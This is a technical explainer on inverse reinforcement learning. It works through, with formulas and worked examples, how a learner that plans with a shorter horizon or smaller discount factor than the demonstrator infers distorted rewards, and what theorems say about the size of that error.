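# Horizon and discount mismatch when rewards are inferred from behaviour

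## Inferring rewards from behaviour, and why the learner plans less far ahead

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent values from its recorded behaviour. These values are represented as a reward, a number for how good each situation is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the inverse problem for machine learning, and researchers have since applied IRL to drivers, helicopter pilots, shoppers and physicians. The demonstrator is the person, animal or program whose behaviour supplies the data, and the learner is the algorithm or analyst that infers a reward from that behaviour.

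A learner can infer little about values from behaviour without an assumption about how the demonstrator plans. Suppose a student dislikes studying but badly wants a degree, and gives up most evenings for two years to earn it. A learner that plans over the whole two years can explain the evenings by the degree, but one that plans only ten weeks ahead can't, because the degree is further away than that for nearly all of the record. It concludes instead that the student enjoys studying. A horizon mismatch is the gap between how far ahead the demonstrator planned and how far ahead the learner plans. The student's supposed enjoyment of studying is a mismatch artifact, a part of the inferred reward that comes from the mismatch and not from what the demonstrator values. Learners often don't plan far enough ahead because doing so takes computing time, and IRL has to plan many times.

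### Rewards, values and the discount factor

IRL usually describes the demonstrator's world as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the demonstrator takes an action a, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) govern which state s′ comes next. Numbers called features, φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and so on, describe each state, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

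The learner tries to infer the reward weights w. In the driving example from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), the features include whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane, and the weights determine how much of one feature a driver would trade for another. Abbeel and Ng remarked that although they could drive competently, they could not confidently write down such weights. This difficulty is the reason for inferring them.

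Later rewards count too, though usually for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The value of a state is the total that an agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible,

V(s) = E[r(s₀) + γr(s₁) + γ²r(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s,

and the value of taking a particular action now and acting well afterwards is

Q(s,a) = r(s) + γE[V(s′)].

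The demonstrator has one discount factor, γ_E, and the learner plans with another, γ_L, which may or may not equal it.

The multipliers 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which serves as a rough planning horizon of 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 10 steps at γ = 0.9. It is rough because over a third of the total weight lies beyond it. Abbeel and Ng chose 0.99 for a grid of 128 by 128 cells so that the horizon would be about as long as the grid is wide. A cutoff that loses almost none of the total reward has to come much later. By their formula, rewards no larger than 1 can add at most ε to the total after log(ε(1 − γ))/log γ steps. For ε = 0.01, that is 917 steps at γ = 0.99 and 66 at γ = 0.9.

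Suppose each step is a week and the student's degree is 100 weeks away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the degree counts for 37 per cent of its full value in this week's decision, and with a factor of 0.9 it counts for about one part in 38,000.

### From a reward to behaviour and back

To get from behaviour to a reward, the learner needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a reward produces behaviour. The simplest is exact optimality: in every state the demonstrator takes an action with the highest Q(s,a). Under that model a single slip is impossible, so IRL researchers usually allow for noise. The noisily optimal model, also called the Boltzmann model, makes better actions exponentially more likely:

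P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows the model approaches exact optimality. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, count these two among the three most common models. The other is maximal causal entropy, in which the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. It leads to the same exponential formula with a slightly different Q.

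Economists call this problem dynamic discrete choice. In their model, the apparent noise comes from private shocks to utility that the analyst cannot observe. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that when these shocks follow the standard distribution, the economists' model and maximum-entropy IRL give the same choice probabilities.

In all of these models, Q depends on the discount factor, so choosing γ_L means assuming something about the demonstrator, even when the learner chooses it for speed. In Skalse and Abate's notation, g is the rule by which the demonstrator turns a true reward R* into behaviour, and f is the learner's model of that rule. With ample data, the learner settles on some reward R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R*). If f and g contain different discount factors, R_h can fit the behaviour perfectly and still be wrong.

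The learner typically searches for R_h in a loop. It starts with a set of weights, plans with them to predict what someone with those weights would do, compares the result with the demonstrations, and adjusts the weights. Abbeel and Ng's version keeps a list of policies, which are rules that assign an action to each state. In each round, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy on the list by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. The loop stops when the margin drops below a set tolerance. Learners that use the noisily optimal model instead adjust the weights to make the recorded actions more probable.

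Even when the loop runs perfectly, it does not identify a unique reward. Kang explains that, for fixed transitions and a fixed γ, two rewards lead to the same noisily optimal behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping, meaning that one equals the other plus the expected value of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state. Economists remove this ambiguity by assuming that the reward of one action in each state is known in advance. Machine learning researchers usually restrict the form of the reward.

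### What the planning step costs

Comparing behaviour and adjusting weights takes little computation compared with planning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that the standard loop replaces a fairly easy problem, imitating an expert, with a hard one that the learner must solve many times.

Kang works through the computation required by the nested algorithm that the economist John Rust published in 1987. For each candidate set of weights, the algorithm computes the values by sweeping repeatedly over the whole state space. Each sweep updates every action in every state and shrinks the remaining error by a factor of γ, so the number of sweeps grows roughly as 1/(1 − γ). Cutting the error to a hundredth of its starting size takes up to 459 sweeps at γ = 0.99 and 44 at γ = 0.9. The size of each sweep is the worse problem, since describing a state with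 six continuous quantities, each divided into ten levels, gives a million states, and using ten quantities gives ten billion. All of this work recurs whenever the weights change, and the number of rounds may itself depend on the horizon, since Abbeel and Ng's upper bound on it grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − γ)² for a fixed tolerance.

The road network in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) has about 200 million states, and each destination creates a slightly different planning problem. The usual method spreads information outward from the destination one road segment at a time, so it needs at least as many steps as there are segments between the two most distant points on the map.

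Some methods avoid the nested loop. Zeng and Garcia (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, replace the two loops with one, and they criticise other fast methods for sacrificing reward accuracy for speed. Economists can also estimate the choice probabilities first and infer rewards from them. According to Kang, this involves using an estimated model of the transitions to simulate on the order of 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so a longer horizon again requires more computation and gives the model's errors more steps over which to build up.

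### Three ways of planning less far ahead

A more direct way to reduce computation is to keep the loop and shorten the planning. In *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023) say that earlier researchers did this deliberately, accepting an approximate policy in each round.

The learner can plan less far ahead by using a smaller discount factor than the demonstrator's (γ_L < γ_E), with everything else unchanged. Every future reward still counts, but its weight falls faster with delay. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) observe that many IRL algorithms take the demonstrator's discount factor as known. They also give a reason for lowering the learner's that is unrelated to computing time. With few demonstrations, a short-sighted learner has fewer policies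 to choose from and so overfits less.

**A cutoff with nothing beyond it.** The learner plans a fixed number of steps, h, and treats everything later as worth zero. MacGlashan and Littman, in *Between Imitation and Intention Learning* (2015), define the shortened value by

Vʰ(s) = max over a of E[R(s,a,s′) + γVʰ⁻¹(s′)], with V⁰ = 0,

where R(s,a,s′) is the reward for that step. The learner plans afresh after every action, so the cutoff moves forward with it, and engineers call this a receding horizon. In a navigation task on a 30-by-30 grid, training took 8.0 seconds with a horizon of 45 steps, enough to reach the goal, against 1.68 seconds with 6 steps and 0.83 seconds with one. MacGlashan and Littman knew what the saving does to the reward. They point out that a one-step learner can reproduce far-sighted behaviour with a reward that has the structure of the far-sighted agent's value function.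 Xu, Gao and Hsu, in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), likewise plan a limited number of steps at a time, in simulated control tasks that range from a pendulum with three state dimensions to a racing car whose state is a 96-by-96 image.

The learner can plan in detail up to a cutoff and use an estimate, called a tail value, for the rewards beyond it. The Google Maps system uses the compute-intensive noisily optimal model for the first stretch of a trip and a faster shortest-path planner for the rest, so a distant destination still affects the next turn. A learned value function can also provide the estimate. The cutoff would cause no distortion if the tail value were exact, so the amount of distortion depends on how accurate the estimate is.

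Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu treat a lower discount factor and a shorter horizon as interchangeable in their analysis, but the two can give an individual reward quite different weights. A reward 20 steps away keeps 12 per cent of its weight when γ_L = 0.9, but none when the learner counts nothing beyond ten steps.

### Other reasons for a wrong reward

An inferred reward can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the horizon, and the remedies differ. The most familiar reason is too little data. A learner that has watched the student for three evenings may have done so during an exam week, and watching more evenings will correct the error. Another reason is a missing reward feature, which has to be added because more data won't make up for it. If the student studies with friends and the learner has no feature for company, the learner includes the pleasure of company in the weight on studying.

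Horizon mismatch remains a problem even when the learner has a complete record and a feature for holding a degree. The learner will still put too much weight on studying, because its shortened plan stops before the degree arrives. The error may not be apparent from the recorded choices either. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay for the AI Alignment Forum, imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes this person likes boring tasks predicts the right action 99 per cent of the time, and a model that has the goal right but some detail of the plan wrong may well be less accurate.

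Their essay also describes the opposite error. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. She cares about the paper but discounts hyperbolically, giving extra weight to the immediate present. After watching her put it off for six days, a learner that assumes she is noisily optimal becomes very confident that she does not care about finishing. A learner that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident of that.

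### Copying behaviour and learning what someone values

How much this matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish two purposes: imitation learning, where the reward is a means of reproducing the demonstrator's behaviour, and preference elicitation, where the aim is to find out what the demonstrator wants.

For imitation, a mismatch artifact can be harmless or even useful. A program that must behave like the student will study in the evenings if its reward function favours studying, and it need not plan two years ahead to do so. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is guaranteed to find a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator's under the unknown true reward, but they state that it need not recover that reward. The natural measure of imitation is policy agreement, the share of states in which the learner's policy picks the demonstrator's action. Policy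 agreement can be high even when the inferred weights are badly wrong, and it may fall if someone plans with the inferred reward over a longer horizon than the learner used.

In preference elicitation, the weights are the result, so an artifact in them is a false statement about the demonstrator. It also makes predictions about changed circumstances wrong, and Zeng and Garcia give such predictions as a main reason for wanting accurate rewards. Suppose the university announces that it will award the degree whether or not anyone studies. The student goes out that evening, but a learner that has inferred a love of studying predicts another night of study. An adviser who relied on that inference would wrongly recommend a second degree. Steinhardt and Evans care about the distinction between enjoying an activity and doing it for a later result because researchers, most prominently Stuart Russell,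 have proposed IRL as a way for powerful AI systems to learn human values, and people spend much of their lives on things they do only for a later result.

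## Calculating how a shorter horizon changes the inferred reward

The value of an action, Q(s,a), is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, call separating these two parts the fundamental challenge of IRL. A learner with the wrong discount factor splits Q(s,a) incorrectly between them, and a short calculation gives the size of the error.

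### Moving the future into the present reward

Let R(s,a,s′) be the demonstrator's reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, and let V_E be the demonstrator's value function, computed with γ_E. If the inferred reward may take any form, the learner can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly with

R_L(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + (γ_E − γ_L)·V_E(s′).

To prove this, suppose the learner plans with R_L and γ_L and values the next state at V_E(s′). An action is then worth

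E[R_L + γ_L V_E(s′)] = E[R + (γ_E − γ_L)V_E(s′) + γ_L V_E(s′)]

= E[R + γ_E V_E(s′)] = Q_E(s,a),

which is the demonstrator's own action value. Equal action values give equal state values, so V_E solves the learner's planning equation as well as the demonstrator's. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why no other solution exists when the discount factor is below 1. Exact optimality and the noisily optimal model both derive choices from action values alone, so they predict the same choices for the learner as for the demonstrator.

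Suppose state A leads to B, and B leads to a goal worth 10, while entering B is worth nothing in itself. With γ_E = 0.9, the demonstrator at A values the move to B at 0.9 × 10 = 9. For a learner with γ_L = 0.5, the goal explains only 0.5 × 10 = 5 of that value, so the learner infers a reward of (0.9 − 0.5) × 10 = 4 for entering B, which brings the total back to 9. The inferred reward for the goal is still 10 because nothing follows it. The learner therefore wrongly concludes that the demonstrator values B for itself rather than as a step towards the goal.

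Unlike the chain, a small problem from *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) involves a choice. Going left gives a reward of 0.5 at each of two steps, while going right gives 0 at the first step and 2 at the second. An agent prefers to go right if its discount factor is above 1/3, so a demonstrator who does not discount goes right. With the true rewards, a learner with γ_L = 0.2 would value right at 0.4 and left at 0.6, and would wrongly predict that the demonstrator goes left. Under R_L, the first step has a reward of 1.6 when going right and 0.9 when going left, which reverses the order of the true first-step rewards. The learner's discounted totals are then 2 for right and 1 for left, the same as the demonstrator's.

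Tessler and Mannor deliberately looked for such substitute rewards, so that an agent trained with a short horizon would perform well over a long one. They prove that one exists for any pair of discount factors. They also note that in a task with a fixed end, the substitute may have to change over time. The formula shows why, since V_E then depends on how many steps remain. A learner that fits a single unchanging reward to people working towards a deadline may therefore fail to match their behaviour exactly.

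*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) uses the same formula to speed up training. The method lowers the discount factor from γ to γ̃ and adds (γ − γ̃)h(s′) to the reward, where h(s′) is an estimate of the long-run value of the next state, s′. If the estimate is exact, the modified reward equals R_L. A programmer using this method knows the original reward and can subtract the added term afterwards, but a mismatched learner infers only the sum and treats all of it as the demonstrator's preference.

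The added rewards accumulate over a longer path. Suppose the goal worth 10 is 20 steps away, with γ_E = 0.99 and γ_L = 0.9. The learner infers a bonus for every step towards the goal, rising from 0.74 at the first step to 0.90 at the last. The demonstrator values the whole path at 8.18. The learner attributes only 1.22 of this to the goal and the other 85 per cent to the bonuses along the way.

When γ_L = 0, the one-step case that MacGlashan and Littman described, R_L becomes R + γ_E V_E(s′), which is the demonstrator's entire action value. Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum-entropy IRL methods tacitly assume the demonstrator is myopic in this way, because they assign probabilities to whole trajectories in a way that effectively treats the value function as constant.

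Other rewards fit the behaviour equally well. Cao and colleagues prove that for a given noisily optimal policy π, a discount factor γ and any function v of the state, exactly one reward yields both that policy and v as its value function:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s),

where λ sets the amount of noise. Writing this once with γ_E and once with γ_L, with v = V_E both times, and subtracting gives the same artifact, (γ_E − γ_L)E[V_E(s′)]. But v is arbitrary, and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts one free number per state. If the demonstrator is exactly optimal, the learner has even more freedom. In the description by Xu and colleagues, it can also subtract any amount from the reward of actions that the demonstrator never takes. R_L is therefore the answer of a learner that gets the demonstrator's values right,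 and its rivals differ from it by potential shaping or by such subtractions.

Setting v to zero gives a useful rival, λ log π(a|s), which anyone can compute from the choice probabilities without knowing a discount factor. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that this reward preserves the differences in value between policies. A planner with the right discount factor could therefore use it to act well in the same environment, although it does not describe what the demonstrator wants.

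### When the reward has fixed features

Most learners infer only one weight for each feature, so the missing future has to go into those weights.

Suppose the demonstrator weighs an effort now against a reward k steps away. The learner holds the weight on effort and the noise level β fixed. (It needs some such convention, because doubling every weight and halving β would leave all its predictions unchanged.) The distant reward contributes w_E·γ_E^k to the demonstrator's decision and w_L·γ_L^k to the learner's prediction. The two are equal when

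w_L = w_E·(γ_E/γ_L)^k.

With 0.99 and 0.9, the ratio in brackets is 1.1, and for k = 20 the learner overstates the weight about 6.7 times.

Many decisions concern a cost or benefit that recurs at every step, such as the running costs that an operator compares with the price of a new bus engine. A steady stream of 1 per step is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, which is 100 for this demonstrator and 10 for this learner. To explain the same choices, the learner has to infer a recurring cost ten times as large as the true one.

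The table compares the demonstrator, whose discount factor is 0.99, with two learners. One learner has a discount factor of 0.9. The other also uses 0.99 but counts only ten steps, starting with the current one.

| When the reward arrives | Worth to the demonstrator (γ_E = 0.99) | Worth to a learner with γ_L = 0.9 | Weight overstated | Worth to a learner with a ten-step cutoff | Weight overstated |
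|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 1 | 1 time (correct) | 1 | 1 time (correct) |
| In 5 steps | 0.95 | 0.59 | 1.6 times | 0.95 | 1 time (correct) |
| In 20 steps | 0.82 | 0.12 | 6.7 times | 0 | No weight is large enough |
| In 40 steps | 0.67 | 0.015 | 45 times | 0 | No weight is large enough |
| At every step | 100 | 10 | 10 times | 9.6 | 10.5 times |

Discount factors that look close can have very different effects. If the learner uses 0.98 when the demonstrator uses 0.99, it overstates a reward 20 steps away by only 22 per cent, but it overstates a steady stream of rewards by a factor of two, because its planning horizon is 50 steps and the demonstrator's is 100.

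The rule gives a single factor only if the delay is the same in every recorded decision. The student's degree is 100 weeks away at the start of the record and one week away at the end, so with the same two discount factors the required inflation falls from nearly 14,000 times to 1.1 times, and no single weight on the degree can fit both ends. The degree's discounted value rises slowly for the student, from 37 per cent of its full value to 99 per cent, but for the learner it stays below 1 per cent for more than a year and then rises steeply. A constant liking for studying is much closer to the student's actual motive over most of those weeks. A learner with a feature for studying will therefore attribute much of the missing motive to that feature, whereas a learner without one would infer an implausibly large reward for the degree.

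### A cutoff with nothing beyond it

The ten-step cutoff and the discount factor of 0.9 give a steady stream of reward nearly the same value, 9.6 and 10 respectively, but they treat single rewards differently. If the demonstrator makes an effort for a reward at step 20, the learner with the cutoff counts only the loss, however much weight it gives the distant reward. It can explain the effort only by assigning reward to something within ten steps that tends to accompany later value.

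Suppose a driver takes a slow detour to reach a motorway that will save half an hour later in the trip. If the learner's horizon ends before the saving begins, it has to explain the detour some other way. If the approach roads are wide and well lit, and the learner has features for width and lighting, it infers that the driver likes such roads. The learner assigns reward to whichever of its features correlate with future value in the recorded trips, so two learners with the same horizon but different features can infer different preferences for the same driver.

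A moving cutoff can also make an agent reverse its ranking of two plans merely because time has passed. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats a cutoff as a discount function that equals 1 up to a certain step and 0 afterwards, and restates an older result that only exponential discounting rules out such reversals. A learner with a ten-step cutoff gives no weight to a reward ten steps away, but almost full weight one step later, when the reward is nine steps away. The demonstrator's motive hardly changes in that step, so the learner has to fit one set of reward weights to behaviour that doesn't show the jump.

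The formula for R_L has no equally simple counterpart here. If the task must end and the learner's reward can take any form, the learner can still match the demonstrator. The reward is built backwards from the last step, with each value chosen so that the learner's action value equals the demonstrator's. Skalse and Abate use this kind of backward construction for discount functions in general.

### Using the inferred reward somewhere else

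The artifact compensates for the shortened horizon only while the environment and the learner's planning stay the same. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) notes that people often use an inferred reward in an environment with different dynamics or starting points. Such changes can alter the delays.

Suppose a worker does chores for a payment that arrives 20 steps later. The payment's true weight is 2, and the discount factors are again 0.99 for the worker and 0.9 for the learner. The worker accepts any chore with a reward penalty below 2 × 0.82 = 1.64. The learner reproduces this limit by raising the payment's weight to 13.5. When the payment arrives after 5 steps, the worker's limit is 1.90, but the learner predicts 7.9, which is about 4.2 times too high. When it arrives after 40 steps, the worker's limit is 1.34, but the learner predicts 0.20, which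 is 15 per cent of the right figure. In general, if a weight is fitted at a delay of k steps and reused at a delay of m steps, the predicted limit is (γ_E/γ_L)^(k−m) times the true one.

An analyst who corrects the discount factor also has to infer the weights again. If the analyst learns that the worker's discount factor is 0.99 but keeps the old weight of 13.5, the payment comes out 6.7 times too valuable at every delay. The prediction for 5 steps gets worse, and the prediction for 20 steps, which was right, becomes wrong.

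A free-form reward can also mislead when a state stops leading to the rewards that used to follow it. In the chain, suppose A also offers an immediate reward of 3, with nothing after it. The demonstrator prefers B, which is worth 9, and the learner predicts this correctly. Then the road from B to the goal is closed. B is now worthless to the demonstrator, who takes the 3 instead. But the learner has assigned a reward of 4 to B itself, so it predicts that the demonstrator will still go there.

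Economists often estimate preferences to predict the effects of such changes. Rawat and Rust describe a model of the Danish car market that estimates consumers' preferences under very high taxes on new cars, then computes what would happen under a lower car tax and a higher petrol tax. A simplified example shows that an artifact can leave one prediction correct and make another wrong. Suppose that buyers keep a car for 15 years and discount by a factor of 0.99 a year, while the learner assumes 0.9. A benefit of 1 a year is worth 14.0 in total at the buyers' discount factor and 7.9 at the learner's, so the learner overstates the yearly benefit of a car by a factor of 1.8. It still correctly predicts the response to a cut in the purchase tax, because buyers pay that tax at once. But a new petrol tax of 1,000 kroner a year deters buyers as much as 14,000 kroner paid today would, and the learner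 treats it as equivalent to only 7,900.

The inferred reward may also fail when the discount factor changes but the environment does not. Skalse and Abate, in their paper on misspecification, describe an agent that can go from one state to another directly or through a third. Raising the reward for entering the middle state by 9 and lowering the reward for leaving it by 10 does not affect the detour's value at a discount factor of 0.9, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Data from a planner with that factor therefore cannot show whether the rewards were changed. At a factor of 0.99, the same changes lower the detour's value by 0.9. Multiplying both changes by 100 increases this loss to 90 but still has no effect on the first planner's behaviour. Skalse and Abate base their worst-case theorem on this.

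### A learner more patient than the demonstrator

If γ_L is larger than γ_E, the artifact changes sign. Suppose the demonstrator in the chain has a discount factor of 0.5 and the learner uses 0.9. The demonstrator values the move to B at 5, but under the learner's discount factor the goal alone would make it worth 9, so the learner infers a reward of −4 for entering B. With fixed features, the learner instead understates distant rewards. For a reward 20 steps away, with discount factors of 0.9 for the demonstrator and 0.99 for the learner, the inferred weight is 15 per cent of the true one. In both cases the learner misreads impatience, which makes a strong desire for something distant look like either a weak desire for it or a dislike of the steps that lead to it.

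*Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Giwa and Lee, 2021) gives an example with five states, a demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.35 and a learner that assumes 0.9. From the first state, the demonstrator takes the short path to a reward of 1 instead of going to a reward of 10 that is further away.

| State | True reward | Inferred reward |
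|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 4 (the reward chosen) | 1 | −0.1 |
| 5 (the reward forgone) | 10 | 9.9 |

The reward that the demonstrator chose has disappeared, and a strongly disliked state now has a slightly positive reward. The best policy under the inferred rewards also takes a different action in the first state. Horizon mismatch cannot fully explain this different action, because the formula for R_L guarantees that some reward reproduces the demonstrator's choices even at a discount factor of 0.9. The learner's algorithm did not find that reward, so the example reflects both the discount factor and a poor fit.

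A single data set can contain mismatch in both directions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers experts who share a reward but plan over different horizons. In its medical illustration, clinicians who wean patients off treatment more aggressively have a smaller discount factor because they prioritise immediate changes in the patient's state. If a learner fitted each clinician separately with the same intermediate discount factor, that factor would be too low for some clinicians and too high for others. The learner would wrongly infer that the clinicians disagree about what is good for patients, when they differ only in how far ahead they look.

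### When the mismatch does no harm

The artifact is (γ_E − γ_L)V_E(s′), so it matters only if V_E(s′) varies. If a shopper's choice between two brands of tea has no effect on any later day, the artifact adds the same amount to both brands' inferred rewards and doesn't change how they compare. Even when actions lead to different states, an addition that is the same for all states is harmless, because, as Rawat and Rust note, shifting every state's value by a constant doesn't change the best policy.

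Rewards that arrive after the same delay also keep the correct weights relative to each other. Suppose a person chooses between two jobs that both start in 20 weeks and differ in pay and location. The mismatch multiplies the inferred weights on pay and location by 6.7, so their ratio is still correct, and a change in the noise level β can account for the common factor. Skalse and Abate's misspecification paper reports that the noisily optimal model is robust to any error in β. But if one of the jobs pays a signing bonus today, the ratios are no longer all correct, because the bonus keeps its true weight while the weights on pay and location are 6.7 times too large.

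A correct tail value removes the artifact for a learner with a lower discount factor, just as it does for one with a cutoff. Suppose the learner plans with γ_L but adds (γ_E − γ_L)h(s′) to each step inside its planner, where h estimates the value of what follows. The reward it needs to infer is then

R(s,a,s′) + (γ_E − γ_L)·(V_E(s′) − h(s′)).

This is the true reward if h equals V_E, and R_L if h is zero. For any h in between, the error in the tail value replaces the tail value.

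The tail value does not need to be right in absolute terms. Cheng and colleagues prove that adding a constant to h changes nothing, and they give the example of an agent that moves left or right along ten states. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy always moves right. At 0.45 with h = 0, the agent becomes short-sighted and no longer always moves right. Using the short-sighted agent's own values for h does not correct this. Moving at random earns even less, but using the values of an agent that does so restores the best policy, because they rise and fall along the chain in the same pattern as the true values.

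However, their guarantee for an imperfect tail value is weak. If h is within ε of the true values, up to a constant, the loss in total reward is at most ε·((1 − γ̃)/(1 − γ))². With γ = 0.99 and γ̃ = 0.9, this is 100ε. Since rewards between 0 and 1 per step add up to at most 100 at γ = 0.99, the bound no longer limits the loss once ε reaches 1. This is a worst-case bound, and the random agent's values show that a crude estimate can be good enough.

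In IRL, V_E depends on the reward that the learner is trying to infer. A tail value computed for one candidate set of weights is wrong for the next, so the learner has to update it whenever the weights change. These updates bring back some of the computation that the shorter horizon was meant to save.

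## What theorems say about a wrong discount factor

R_L reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour at the learner's discount factor, but so do infinitely many other rewards, and a learner might return any of them. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in 2024 that some of these rewards are badly wrong, however close the two discount factors are. In 2022, Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan proved that, under certain conditions, a small error in the behavioural model causes only a small error in the reward. The two results are compatible because Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward, while Hong, Bhatia and Dragan assume that the data determine a single reward.

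### Potential shaping cancels at only one discount factor

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′, where Φ assigns a number to every state. An agent that moves to s′ gains γΦ(s′) now and loses Φ(s′) on the next move, which discounting reduces to γΦ(s′). These gains and losses cancel along the path, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which no action can change.

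The cancellation fails if the planner's discount factor differs from the one in the shaping term. Suppose a learner adds shaping at γ_L, and someone then plans with the result at γ_E. The added reward is

γ_LΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ_EΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ_L − γ_E)Φ(s′).

The bracketed part is harmless shaping at γ_E, but the last term is a real reward for reaching s′. It resembles the artifact in R_L, except that an arbitrary function Φ replaces the demonstrator's values. Multiplying Φ by a thousand makes this reward a thousand times larger without changing the learner's predictions, so even a tiny gap between the discount factors can produce a large reward if Φ is large enough.

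Skalse and Abate illustrate this with the earlier detour through a middle state. Suppose the direct route earns a reward of 1, entering the middle state earns 0 and leaving it earns 2. With γ_E = 0.99, the demonstrator values the detour at 1.98, 0.98 more than the direct route. This advantage determines how often a noisily optimal demonstrator takes the detour, so a learner with γ_L = 0.9 has to reproduce it.

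| Reward | Entering the middle state | Leaving it | Direct route | Advantage of the detour at 0.9 | Advantage of the detour at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| R_L | 0.18 | 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Smallest reward that fits | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.35 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| R_L plus shaping with Φ = 20 at the middle state | 18.18 | −18 | 1 | 0.98 | −0.64 |

The last three rewards all predict the demonstrator's choices perfectly with a discount factor of 0.9. But anyone who plans with the last one at 0.99 takes the direct route, which the demonstrator likes less. This reversal requires a Φ above about 13 at the middle state. If the learner had used 0.989 instead of 0.9, the reversal would still have been possible, but only with a Φ above about 980.

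### Measuring how wrong a reward is

The numerical difference between two reward functions is a poor measure of error. Doubling every reward creates a large difference but changes no decision. Multiplying a reward function by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two functions that are almost equal numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and Abate therefore use a distance called STARC, short for standardised reward comparison. For a given environment and discount factor, it compares two rewards in three steps:

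1. Replace each reward by the smallest one (by sum of squares) that differs from it only by potential shaping or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward.
2. Divide each result by its length, so that overall scale no longer matters.
3. Take half the straight-line distance between the two.

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance limits how much the demonstrator can lose if someone optimises the inferred reward instead of the true one. In the detour example there is only one real choice, so R_L is at distance 0 from the true reward at γ = 0.99, and the reward with Φ = 20 is at distance 1.

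By Skalse and Abate's formula, two rewards at a distance of 0.5 are at an angle of 60 degrees, while orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart. Skalse and Abate therefore slightly overstate the difference when they describe a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, meaning that the two rewards have almost nothing to do with each other. A distance of 0.5 also separates any reward that distinguishes between policies from one that ranks all policies equally. So if a learner's error isn't guaranteed to be below 0.5, the learner isn't guaranteed to do better than one that infers no preferences at all.

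### The worst-case theorem

Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model robust to a particular mistake, with tolerance ε, if every reward that the learner could infer despite the mistake lies within ε of the true one. Any two rewards for which the learner's model predicts the same behaviour must also lie within ε of each other. Their theorem covers every model whose predictions do not change under potential shaping, including exact optimality, the noisily optimal model and maximal causal entropy. If γ_L and γ_E differ at all, no such model is robust with a tolerance below 0.5. This holds in any environment where the choice of action affects what happens next in at least one state.

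The proof uses a reward S that consists entirely of potential shaping at one discount factor, say 0.9. A planner with that discount factor gets the same total from S whatever it does, and the same is true of −S, so it behaves identically under both. At any other discount factor, some policies earn more than others under S, and −S reverses their ranking, so the distance between the two rewards is 1. If the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.9 and the true reward is either S or −S, the learner observes the same behaviour in both cases and must infer the same reward. Any reward it infers is at least 0.5 away from at least one of them.

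The STARC distance also needs a discount factor. The theorem holds whichever one the analyst picks, but the choice affects which demonstrators are exposed to a large error. If the analyst measures at γ_E, the error can be large for every demonstrator. The learner can start from any reward that fits and add any amount of shaping at γ_L, and enough shaping in one direction or the other brings the distance from the true reward to at least 0.5, or arbitrarily close to it. If the analyst measures at γ_L, all the noisily optimal learner's candidate rewards are equivalent, and a large error requires a demonstrator whose reward contains an unusually large amount of shaping at γ_E.

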